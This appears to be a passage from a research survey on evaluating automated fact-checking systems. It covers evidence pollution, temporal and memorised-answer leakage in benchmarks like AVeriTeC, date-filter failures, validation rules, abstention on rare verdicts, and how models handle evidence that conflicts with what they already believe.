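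A coordinated campaign could also exploit the way a system resolves disagreements. One method Ge and colleagues tested takes a separate answer from each passage and uses the majority answer. They point out that this fails whenever misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. Anyone who can publish enough pages can create that majority.

*Mitigating GenAI-Powered Evidence Pollution for Out-Of-Context Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested one kind of fact-checking, the detection of genuine photographs with false captions. It found that false evidence written by GPT-4 from basic prompts was enough to make detectors substantially less accurate. The paper described large-scale pollution of this kind as still emerging in January 2025. AVeriTeC and AVerImaTeC do not test for it because their distractors are irrelevant pages, not pages written to support a false claim.

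## Later evidence and memorised answers that inflate scores

Benchmarks use old claims whose answers have already been published. A system can get those answers in two ways. In temporal leakage, it finds evidence that appeared after the claim. In parametric leakage, the verdict model has learned the outcome from its training data and needs no evidence. Both can make a system score higher than it would on a new claim.

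Later evidence usually raises a system's score, but it can also lower it, as the claim that COVID-19 is man-made shows. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) recounts that Facebook at first removed posts making this claim, but allowed them again on 27 May 2021, when the idea of a laboratory origin had begun to attract serious attention. A system that reads only articles from April 2020 would probably answer "refuted", while one that also reads articles from 2021 might answer "not enough evidence". If the benchmark's label dates from 2020, the second answer would be marked wrong, even though it draws on more evidence.

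### Evidence taken from the fact-check itself

The most obvious leak is a search result that contains the fact-check. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, looked for such results in MultiFC. This dataset pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with evidence from Google searches. They flagged a result if it came from a fact-checking site or contained a telltale phrase. Of 16,244 false or misleading claims, 69.7% had at least one flagged result. They then read samples and found leaks for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones, which puts the true share at about 77%.

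Excluding the claim's own fact-check does not solve this, because other organisations check the same claim and other sites repeat the findings. One leak was a Pinterest page that called a story about the country singer Merle Haggard's estate fake news.

Glockner and colleagues trained a small language model to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results. It correctly predicted the ratings of 59% of the claims with flagged leaks and 26% of the others. The two groups had different mixes of ratings, but leaked evidence still affected the results when the researchers tested the same claims with and without it. The model was almost as accurate without seeing the claim (51.3%) as with it (51.9%), so it can hardly have been comparing claims with evidence.

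Removing the leaks exposes a harder problem, because often no refutation exists until a fact-checker writes one. For example, no newspaper had a reason to report that half a million sharks would not be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Fact-checkers refuted the claim that this could happen by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used a substance harvested from sharks. Glockner and colleagues examined 75 false claims and found that fact-checkers had refuted 49 by relying on where the claim came from and only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted it. A system that searches only for contradicting evidence will therefore miss many false claims, unless the fact-check itself leaks into the results.

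AVeriTeC's date limit is meant to prevent such leaks, but in the 2024 competition a date-format error let later pages, including human fact-checks of the claims being tested, into the knowledge store for some of the 1,215 new test claims. The error did not affect the 1,000 older test claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the two groups and found average scores of 0.30 on the newer claims and 0.27 on the older ones. They concluded that the error had no major effect on any group of teams, noting that one team that searched Google instead of the store also did better on the newer claims.

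Their figures are consistent with a larger effect. The 12 store-based systems in their overview scored 5 points higher on the newer claims on average, while the three that used Google changed by −3, +2 and −1 points. AIC CTU, which came third overall, scored 10 points higher on the newer claims and would have come fifth on the older ones alone. Three Google-based systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the newer claims may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if the leaked pages helped. The organisers have since released a corrected store.

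Leaked fact-checks can also lower a system's score, as in the COVID-19 example. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, examined 20 development claims by hand and found PolitiFact and FactCheck.org articles among the evidence for some of them. Their system used these articles to reach what the researchers considered the correct verdict, but the annotators had often chosen "not enough evidence", so the benchmark counted the system's verdict as wrong.

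### Why date filters let later pages through

Even without a formatting error, a date limit depends on the accuracy of the search engine's filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested two such filters on about 390 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they collected up to about 100 pages that supposedly dated from before the question opened, then used a language model to check each page for later information.

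| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong hint or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The language model matched human labels exactly for 76% of a sample of 134 pages, so the percentages are approximate. But the examples are convincing, and they show four ways for later information to get in:

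- **Updated pages.** A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- **Related articles.** A 2016 article contained nothing new itself, but a box beside it linked to a story about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggests that there had not been one.

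Older questions had more leaks. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. A benchmark of old claims therefore probably becomes less reliable each year for systems that search the live web. A fixed knowledge store doesn't gain new leaks over time, but it keeps any that were present when the organisers collected it.

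Even a better filter would leave some traces of later knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that Google ranks pages from 2022 with today's algorithm. A page that seemed minor at the time may now rank first because of what happened afterwards.

To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A language model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer. This difference exaggerates the effect of leaks in an ordinary search, because the model read only leaking pages in the second case and every question had at least one page with the answer.

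In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) separated the effects of search from those of memory by testing three models on 827 questions that were settled only after all three had been trained. They split each model's reasoning into single statements and weighted each by its influence on the prediction. With date-filtered search, 16.7–18.5% of the weighted reasoning relied on later information, compared with 0.6% or less when the models had only an instruction to respect the date. The models could not have memorised these outcomes, so nearly all of the later information must have come from the search. Checking every statement's date and discarding late ones reduced the share to 2.7–4.2%.

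Later evidence probably inflates scores less in fact-checking than in forecasting. A forecasting question is about a future event, so a page published later can easily give away the answer. Most claims in fact-checking are about past events, and an article published a month after the claim may only repeat what people could already read when it was made.

### How much later evidence adds to accuracy

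Lu and Setiawan measured the effect on fact-checking directly. They used the AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted, along with the answers annotators had recorded as reference evidence. AVeriTeC does not give publication dates for these sources, so the researchers looked for a date in each page's web address and then in the information publishers embed in the page. If neither had one, they used the date of the page's copy in the Internet Archive. A copy archived before the claim shows that the page already existed, but a later copy leaves it unclear whether the page came before the claim, because it may have been online for years before anyone archived it.

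Researchers found a usable publication date for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 419 of those dates (18.8%) were later than the claim. This is a surprisingly high share for a benchmark designed to exclude later evidence. The researchers did not check a sample of the dates by hand, so some may be wrong.

They then gave the language model Qwen3-14B up to five answers per claim and asked whether the claim was true. Accuracy was 0.782 when they kept only answers that they could show were no later than the claim, and 0.844 when they kept all answers.

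| Claims | Number | Accuracy with earlier evidence only | Accuracy with all evidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence shown to be earlier | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 9.0 |
| Some evidence shown to be earlier | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 6.3 |

Much of the 6.3-point gap may reflect missing evidence rather than hindsight. For 54% of the claims, the model had some evidence in one version and none in the strict version. Among the other 46%, the gap was 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan call an upper limit on strict hindsight because the filter also removed undated pages. Since that gap applies to only 46% of the claims, it adds about 1.4 points to the overall figure, so their summary is not quite right to describe 3.1 of the 6.3 points as hindsight. The remaining 4.9 points come from the claims with no evidence in the strict version, and an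 unknown part of that may be hindsight too.

The missing dates make a more exact estimate impossible. The filter removed 68% of the answers that the model would otherwise have read, but only about one in nine of the removed answers had a reliable date after the claim. The rest had no date or only a late archive copy, and many were probably old enough to be fair evidence.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. On QuanTemp++, a collection of numerical claims, the overall gap was only 0.05 points. About 91% of its evidence passed the date filter, so the two versions of the test were nearly the same. A leakage estimate from AVeriTeC should therefore not be applied to other benchmarks without checking the dates of their evidence.

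### What the model already knows

Qwen3-14B labelled 75.3% of the same AVeriTeC claims correctly without any evidence, only three points below its result with earlier evidence. To find out how much of this accuracy came from memory, Lu and Setiawan replaced names, places and dates in 2,554 claims with placeholders and again provided no evidence.

| | Original claims | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
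| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Recall of supported claims | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Recall of refuted claims | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Removing the names and dates hardly changed accuracy, but the model then recognised only 13% of the true claims, down from 42%. It had mostly defaulted to answering "false", which is often correct because 68% of these claims are refuted. For example, it gave the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 a probability of 1.00 with the names and dates, and 0.00 without them.

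Masking also makes a claim harder to check for reasons unrelated to memorised outcomes. "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a statement that some country had developed a vaccine to fight some person, which nobody could verify, because the software mislabelled COVID-19 as a person. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, a model trained on text from before 2018, so its training data could not have included most of the outcomes. Its recall of supported claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69 when they masked the names. Another recent model, phi-4, showed the same drop as Qwen3-14B, and the researchers conclude that memorised outcomes explain most of it.

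However, GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison because it had little ability to lose. It was right about only 61% of the original claims, less than a program that always answers "refuted". The names also let a model use background information from before the claim, such as who Kanye West is and what he had already announced. The experiment shows that the model's verdicts depend heavily on information it has learned about the people and places in a claim, but it cannot separate information about the outcome from information that was available at the time.

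Memory alone does not produce a high score when a system has to choose among all four verdicts. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o without evidence gave the correct verdict on 53.2% of the AVeriTeC development claims, below the 61.0% it would have scored by always answering "refuted". A system that combined GPT-4o with the knowledge store reached 72.4%. Conditional accuracy, which also requires a system's evidence to pass a check, limits the role of memory further, although a model that remembers a story may also know what to search for, which can help it pass.

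### Testing on claims newer than the model

The usual way to avoid parametric leakage is to test a model on claims that appeared after its knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether this works by testing six language models on 901 English-language claims that fact-checkers had published between October and December 2025. The latest known cut-off was August 2025, for GPT-5.2, though two developers had not disclosed their models' cut-offs.

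Each model wrote a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. Another language model extracted evidence from this article and from the human fact-check, and a program matched the two sets, much as in the original AVeriTeC score. The researchers measured similarity in three ways, one based on shared words and two on embeddings, and flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed the threshold on all three. The share of claims flagged ranged from 17.09% for GPT-5.2 to 29.30% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

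He and colleagues offer two explanations. Some new claims are about old facts. In December 2025, for example, fact-checkers looked into a claim that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The BBC had reported this in 2022. Other claims are new, but a model can assess them by combining old facts. One said that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The models had learned that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. These facts make the claim very doubtful, although he could have announced a run despite being too young to serve.

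The flagged shares are rough estimates because similar evidence does not prove that a model remembered anything. The two embedding measures agreed with human judgements on only 76% and 82% of a sample of 180 claims. GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, had a higher flagged share (22.97%) than GPT-5.2, whose data ends nearly two years later. If the method mainly detected recent training data, GPT-5.2 should have the higher share. The result fits better with the explanation that many new claims involve old facts.

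The models then checked the claims with access to Google. All six did better on their flagged claims than on the others, by 5 to 11 points in accuracy and 2 to 11 points in macro-F1, although the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest macro-F1 on flagged claims (61.22%), while GPT-5.2 had the highest on the others (52.81%). He and colleagues attribute the higher scores on flagged claims to contamination, but these claims might be easier even for a model that remembered nothing, because well-known old facts are easier to find on the web.

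Only 154 claims stayed below the threshold for every model on every measure. On these, the best macro-F1 was 55.93%, and the models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%. Always answering "refuted" would have given 68% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 27%.

Results from the 2026 AVerImaTeC competition seem to be evidence against the idea that memorised answers inflate scores. Cao and colleagues split the test claims at January 2025, the knowledge cut-off of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the winning team used. Every system except REVEAL's did better on the newer claims. HUMANE, for instance, scored 0.73 on them and 0.53 on the older ones. The organisers think evidence for recent events is probably easier to find.

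That may be true, but only 22 of the 352 claims were from after the cut-off, so a single claim changes a system's score on them by 4.5 points. HUMANE scored 0.73 on these claims, with a rough 95% range of 0.52 to 0.87, which includes its score on the older claims. The agreement between systems adds little evidence because they all checked the same 22 claims, and if those happened to be easy, nearly every system would benefit. Comparing the two groups also doesn't show how much memory helped on the older claims, since easier evidence for the newer ones could have hidden the effect.

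Cao and colleagues add that earlier competitions showed the same trend. The 2024 competition is weak evidence for this, because its newer claims were the ones with leaked fact-checks in the store.

### When using later knowledge is legitimate

An automated fact-checker in public use has no reason to ignore stored information. If someone asks today whether a town cancelled its fireworks for a walrus, a system that can draw on the 2022 reports is more useful than one that cannot. A model's stored knowledge can help with past events, as He and colleagues accept. Glockner and colleagues say that systems should use existing fact-checks to recognise previously checked claims. That task needs its own test, because finding the right fact-check for a repeated claim does not show that a system can investigate a new one.

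Later evidence is also necessary when a reader wants to know what is true now. A system restricted to articles from April 2020 would give that reader an outdated answer about the origin of COVID-19. The restriction makes sense for judging whether Facebook's decision to remove the posts was reasonable, since Facebook could not have used later articles. It also makes sense for estimating how well a system will check new claims, which have no later evidence yet.

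Background knowledge from before the claim doesn't inflate scores in the same way, because a system has it for new claims too. Knowing the minimum age for senators, for example, will help a system check the next false story about a teenage candidate. The 154 claims remaining in He and colleagues' study therefore test how a system handles unfamiliar claims, and scores on them are probably lower than they would be on a typical day's new claims.

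Even facts that a model legitimately remembers are less useful to readers without a source to check, and they may be out of date. A model trained only on articles from early 2020 could confidently reject a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and readers could not tell that its information was old. Systems can reduce this risk by using memory to decide what to search for and basing the verdict on dated sources that readers can open.

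## Errors made after the evidence has been found

An automated fact-checker can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. The verdict model may apply a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did, or its reasoning may reach the right answer while its output gives the wrong label. A single score for the whole system does not distinguish these errors from failed searches, so Pavlíček and colleagues studied where errors arise by following the reference evidence from the document collection to the final verdict.

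### Wrong verdicts on complete evidence

The study used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (which were written to trip up fact-checking systems) and 100 from AVeriTeC. One small verdict model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judged every claim from at most eight passages. The system first searched the tiny stores described earlier, which contained only reference evidence. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own store with the annotators' questions and answers. Reference evidence existed for 228 claims, and for 226 of those a single search gave the model a complete set of it.

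The system still got 78 claims wrong. Its accuracy was 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC, where always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%. Of the 78 errors, 62 were on claims with reference evidence, and the model had complete evidence for 56 of those.

According to one FEVER claim, Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly judged the claim refuted, and it marked the passage as refuting, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough evidence", so the final answer was still wrong.

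The most common error was abstaining on a claim that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the model had complete evidence. In 15 of the 33, the model itself returned "not enough evidence". In the other 18, it returned a different verdict, which a validation rule overturned.

### Rules that overturn correct verdicts

Validation rules are checks that a program applies to the model's answer, to stop the system from asserting something it cannot back up. This system had four:

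- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the model marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of supported also needs the model to report that the evidence covers everything in the claim.
- A verdict of conflicting evidence needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
- If the claim reports what somebody said, a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said it and when.

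A verdict that breaks any of these rules becomes "not enough evidence". With the small stores, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten changes made a correct verdict wrong, five corrected a wrong verdict, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another. On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

The rule about reported statements caused most of the damage, withdrawing seven correct verdicts in ten interventions. Any verb on a list of reporting verbs triggers the rule. It was triggered by a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, and by the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states", where the software mistook the noun "states" for a verb.

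That is a bug, and a better trigger would remove some of the loss. The Labor Day error needs a different fix. In five cases the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. The rules caught each one but could only abstain. Taking the verdict from the model's markings of the passages would have produced the right label in all five cases.

Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the verdict both before and after the rules apply. Without that record, their model appeared to refute too few AVeriTeC claims, when in many cases it had refuted the claim and a program had withdrawn the refutation. The researchers do not recommend dropping the rules, since a verdict with no passage behind it is of little use to a reader.

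### Why models abstain

The 15 abstentions that came from the model itself mostly reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. On the Wikipedia claims, the model abstained when the evidence contained no explicit statement, where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not refute the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film when the passage described it as science fiction. That abstention was reasonable, because a film can be both.

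The model's behaviour on AVeriTeC is harder to defend. In four cases the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model replied that this was not evidence about the event itself. But Glockner and colleagues found that professional fact-checkers often refute claims by tracing them to such sources. In four other cases the model failed to take a simple step such as dividing one figure by another to check a percentage. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed these categories and nobody checked them independently, so they are only a rough guide. The split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts comes directly from the saved replies.

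The researchers gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, to see whether the problem was specific to one small model. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER and from 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC. In its final verdicts, every model abstained on some claims labelled supported or refuted. The number ranged from 17 to 82 out of 215, and the 9-billion-parameter model from the main study had the fewest. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models abstained. The researchers had not checked whether the evidence in this test was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been justified.

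Eight of the ten models, including the largest, sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted all their confident markings of the passages. The validation rules again removed more correct verdicts (57) than they produced (22), even though this test did not use the faulty rule about reported statements. The effect differed widely between models. One had a net loss of 15 correct verdicts, mainly because it tended to report that the evidence covered too little of the claim, while another had a net gain of four. A developer who switches models therefore needs to test the rules again.

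### The same claims in the full collections

When the system searched all of Wikipedia and the full AVeriTeC stores, its accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. Missing evidence explained surprisingly little of the drop on Wikipedia. The system was right about 101 of the 128 claims with reference evidence in both conditions.

Nearly all of the drop in correct verdicts with the full Wikipedia came from claims labelled "not enough evidence", where the number correct fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. For most of these claims, the small stores contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. The full Wikipedia has plenty of related text, and the model usually treated it as enough to support or refute the claim. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, but nobody checked whether the additional text justified them.

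On AVeriTeC, the loss was mainly on refuted claims, where the system got 20 of 66 right instead of 42. Poor retrieval clearly contributed to the overall 29-point drop, since the system seldom found all the pages the annotators had cited. The drop also reflects text that was harder to use, because the full stores held raw web pages, while the small stores held the annotators' own answers, written with the verdict in mind.

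More searching did not recover the loss. The researchers tried a system that prompted the model to decide whether to search again, one that worked through a list of questions, and an agent that chose its own searches. The agent made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, while a single search took about one. Compared with the single search, the agent's accuracy was 4 points higher on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, but all three differences were within the range of chance. On 714 additional Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%. The agent sometimes found the complete evidence but left it out of its final selection. In a repeat run, the system that could search again gained one to four points, which is small compared with the loss.

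Follow-up searching does not always fail. Malon's system, which used the much larger GPT-4o and the live web, did far better when it could read one answer before writing the next question. A 9-billion-parameter model may be too weak to plan a search.

The study was also limited because it had only about 100 claims per dataset, and the researchers had already used all 293 while developing the system. They do not know how much this affected the results, or in which direction. The 714 additional claims were new to them, and the single search did about as well on those as on the original Wikipedia claims. They did not run a similar check for AVeriTeC.

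Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, that retrieval is the main bottleneck. When they replaced retrieved documents with reference evidence on four datasets, the accuracy of two Llama 3.1 models rose by 14 to 22 points. Even with that large improvement, about half of the errors or more would remain on all four datasets. With evidence from a keyword search, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was wrong about 29% of AVeriTeC claims, and a 14-point gain would reduce that to about 15%. On SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims, its error rate would fall from about 53% to 35%. These estimates are rough because the researchers measured the gain against a slightly different keyword search.

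Their results also show that poor evidence can be worse than none. On ClimateCheck, the larger Llama model was right 54% of the time when given only the claim and 35% when also given retrieved abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with a leading closed model, which also did worse with retrieved evidence. Finding evidence and judging it are hard to separate completely, because a better verdict model would make fewer errors when given bad search results.

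### Different verdicts on identical requests

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the single-search system twice with settings that should make its answers repeatable. With the small stores, the model received the same request in both runs for each of the 293 claims, but it changed its verdict on 20 of them. With the full collections, 32 verdicts changed.

In the first comparison, 11 of the 20 changes affected whether the verdict was correct, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so benchmark accuracy changed by only one claim per dataset. Someone checking a single claim would still have had about a 1 in 15 chance of getting a different answer the second time. With the full collections, the average scores changed too, by 2 to 5 points, which is as large as many of the differences between search methods that such studies report.

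The software that ran the model may have caused the differences between runs. It had been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour and, according to its logs, reusing stored results from earlier requests. When one loaded copy of the model handled every call, the single-search replies matched an earlier run for 292 of 293 claims. However, the researchers did not isolate the cause, and one of the differences remains unexplained.

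The order of the passages can also change the verdict. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had the same 9-billion-parameter model judge 300 AVeriTeC claims five times, shuffling the passages each time. All five verdicts agreed on only 200 claims. The majority verdict was correct for 196 claims, compared with 186 for a single reading. This gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% range 0.3 to 6.7) required about five times the computation.

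They also tested a more elaborate procedure in which models collect quotations for and against the claim and another model checks them. When they let this procedure override the single reading whenever it reached a verdict, they got 195 correct answers with a similar amount of computation. On this evidence, a developer with computation to spare might as well use the simpler vote.

### The two verdicts systems rarely get right

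In all three recent competitions, systems scored near zero on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The table gives the conditional accuracy for each verdict, using figures from Schlichtkrull and colleagues, Akhtar and colleagues and Cao and colleagues.

| Reference verdict | 2024 average | 2025 average | 2026 average | Best team, 2024 / 2025 / 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
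| Supported | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.76 / 0.27 / 0.65 |
| Refuted | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.40 / 0.57 |
| Not enough evidence | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.31 / 0.10 / 0.14 |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.06 / 0.29 |

The scores for the rare verdicts are based on few claims. The 2026 test set had about 21 claims with not enough evidence and 7 with conflicting evidence, so the best score on conflicting evidence, 0.29, means that HUMANE got two of seven right. But a pattern this consistent over three years and dozens of systems is unlikely to be due to chance.

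This is partly because the benchmark rewards teams for avoiding these verdicts. In the 2025 test set, refuted claims were about 17 times as common as claims with not enough evidence. If the evidence for a claim looks five times more typical of "not enough evidence" than of "refuted", the odds still favour "refuted" by 17 to 5, so giving that answer maximises the expected score. Some teams dropped the rare verdicts altogether. Papelo barred its model from using them in 2024 because the model predicted them too often. This is sensible in a competition but bad for users, who may be told that an unproven claim is false.

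The evidence requirement probably lowers the scores further. When annotators could not settle a claim, their reference evidence may include questions they could not answer. A system can reach the right verdict and still fail because it reports different unanswered questions.

In the human evaluations, people read a system's evidence and chose a verdict from it, and the organisers compared this with the system's own verdict. Because both verdicts were based on the same evidence, neither the search nor the evidence score can explain the results.

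| Verdict people drew from the evidence | System gave the same verdict, 2024 | System gave the same verdict, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 76% | 80% |
| Refuted | 85% | 77% |
| Not enough evidence | 22% | 24% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 36% | 6% |

When people thought the evidence was insufficient, the systems answered "refuted" 60% of the time in 2024 and 41% in 2025. Some of these answers will be because systems were designed to avoid rare verdicts, so the table does not measure how well the underlying models can recognise weak evidence.

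The 300-claim experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues is a better test of how models handle rare verdicts, because nobody had tuned the models to favour common ones and the sample contained 45 claims of each rare type. Each model read the reference evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. The 9-billion-parameter model correctly labelled 33 of the 45 "not enough evidence" claims, so even a small model can recognise such claims. But it gave that verdict to 93 claims in total, so the verdict was right only about a third of the time.

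The researchers also removed the reference evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. The models and the auditing procedure then gave a definite verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims, so they can evidently recognise evidence that is mostly irrelevant. They seem to have more trouble with text that is on the right subject but doesn't settle the claim, as they did with the full Wikipedia.

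Conflicting evidence is much harder. The 9-billion-parameter model recognised 7 of the 45 cases. Two of the three larger models recognised one each, and the third recognised none. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that current models reason poorly about conflicting sources. Cherry-picking is also difficult because the model has to decide whether something the claim leaves out, such as the 2018 rise in the greenhouse example, is important enough to make the claim misleading.

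People disagree about such cases too. Usmanova and colleagues found ambiguous labels on the border between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" in all four of their datasets. When two annotators relabelled a sample of the systems' errors, their kappa was only 0.55. Some of the errors that benchmarks count on these verdicts are therefore reasonable differences of opinion, but these can hardly account for scores this close to zero.

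### When the evidence contradicts what the model believes

A verdict model often leans towards one verdict on a claim before it reads any evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested what happens when the evidence contradicts that verdict. They repeatedly asked seven models whether each claim was true, without giving them evidence, and counted a model as confident about a claim if it always gave the same answer.

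If the model's answer was right, the researchers then gave the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by swapping names in genuine evidence or reversing its meaning. If the answer was wrong, they gave the model the genuine evidence. A good verdict model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. The table shows the results for claims on which the models were confident.

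| Model | Kept a right answer despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong answer after genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% |

Sun and colleagues summarise the two rates in a margin:

margin = share of right answers kept + share of wrong answers corrected − 1

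A positive margin means that genuine evidence is more likely to correct the model than false evidence is to mislead it. For confident answers, only DeepSeek-v3 has a positive margin (0.72 + 0.41 − 1 = 0.13), while Gemini's is almost exactly zero. The study's overall margins add the results for confident and uncertain answers, and range from +0.235 for DeepSeek-v3 to −0.661 for Llama3-8B.

Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model without evidence, at 88%, but its accuracy fell to 45% when it was given false evidence. DeepSeek-v3 fell from 64% to the same level, so Qwen3-32B's drop was larger even relative to its starting accuracy. Accuracy without evidence is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to give verdicts.

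It is debatable whether following false evidence is a fault in the model. Fact-checkers are supposed to base their verdicts on evidence, and a model that always relied on its memory could not check new claims. Failing to accept genuine evidence is harder to excuse. Even the best model in this respect kept more than half of its confident errors after being shown such evidence.

The researchers also tested 3,995 claims about events in 2024 and 2025, which the models had got wrong without evidence. When given the evidence, Llama3-8B was still wrong about only 3%, compared with 74% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 75% for Phi-4. But all of these claims were true, so a model that accepts any evidence it is given would do very well. Llama3-8B had also been among the models most easily misled by false evidence, which suggests that it did well here partly because it accepts evidence too readily.

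The test required models to choose between true and false and excluded cases where they declined to answer. A fact-checker that can abstain might handle such conflicts better.

### Which errors shrink with better models

Larger models are not always better at this task. In the 300-claim experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 186 claims correctly, while the 27-billion-parameter version judged 156 correctly. The two did equally well on refuted claims, but the larger model correctly labelled 44 of 105 supported claims, against 72 for the smaller one, mostly because it abstained more. When the larger model gave a verdict, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller one, but that difference could be due to chance.

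The sample had unusually many claims with rare verdicts, which should have favoured a cautious model. If each model kept the same accuracy on each type of claim, but the types occurred in the proportions of the 2025 test set, the smaller model would be right about 69% of the time and the larger one about 63%. Always answering "refuted" would be right 72% of the time. Both models were given the reference evidence. However, the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped with inferences and arithmetic.

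Larger models seem to handle conflicts between memory and evidence better. Within the Llama 3 family, Sun and colleagues found that the margin rose to 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which was both harder to mislead and easier to correct than the 8-billion-parameter model. These results come from one family of older models, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

The 2026 competition included much stronger models. The top three teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and scored between 0.51 and 0.65 on supported claims, while two teams using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.00 and 0.24. Better searching accounts for some of that gap. On claims without enough evidence, the top three systems scored 0.00, 0.05 and 0.14, about the same as the two small ones. More capable models have so far clearly improved scores on the common verdicts but have hardly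 improved at abstaining when the evidence is insufficient.

None of these studies traced errors in the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from a related task, summarising a supplied document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 on which the latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated, or added things their source did not support, at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. The risk of misreading the evidence for a single claim is probably lower, because a summary makes many statements.

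## Fact-checking in languages other than English

FEVER, AVeriTeC and AVerImaTeC contain only English claims. Their scores are a poor guide to how well a system checks claims in Urdu or Yoruba, because language can cause additional errors at every stage. Fact-checkers may have covered too few claims in the language to build a benchmark. The evidence may not be online, or it may exist only in English, in which case the search has to match the claim with a page in another language and the verdict model has to understand both. In a test, the scoring model may also have to compare evidence across languages. Translating the claim into English first avoids some of these problems but adds translation errors.

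Even widely spoken languages can have a severe shortage of online documents. *UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 232 million people speak Urdu, but less than 0.5% of online content is in the language.

### Which parts of the task the datasets test

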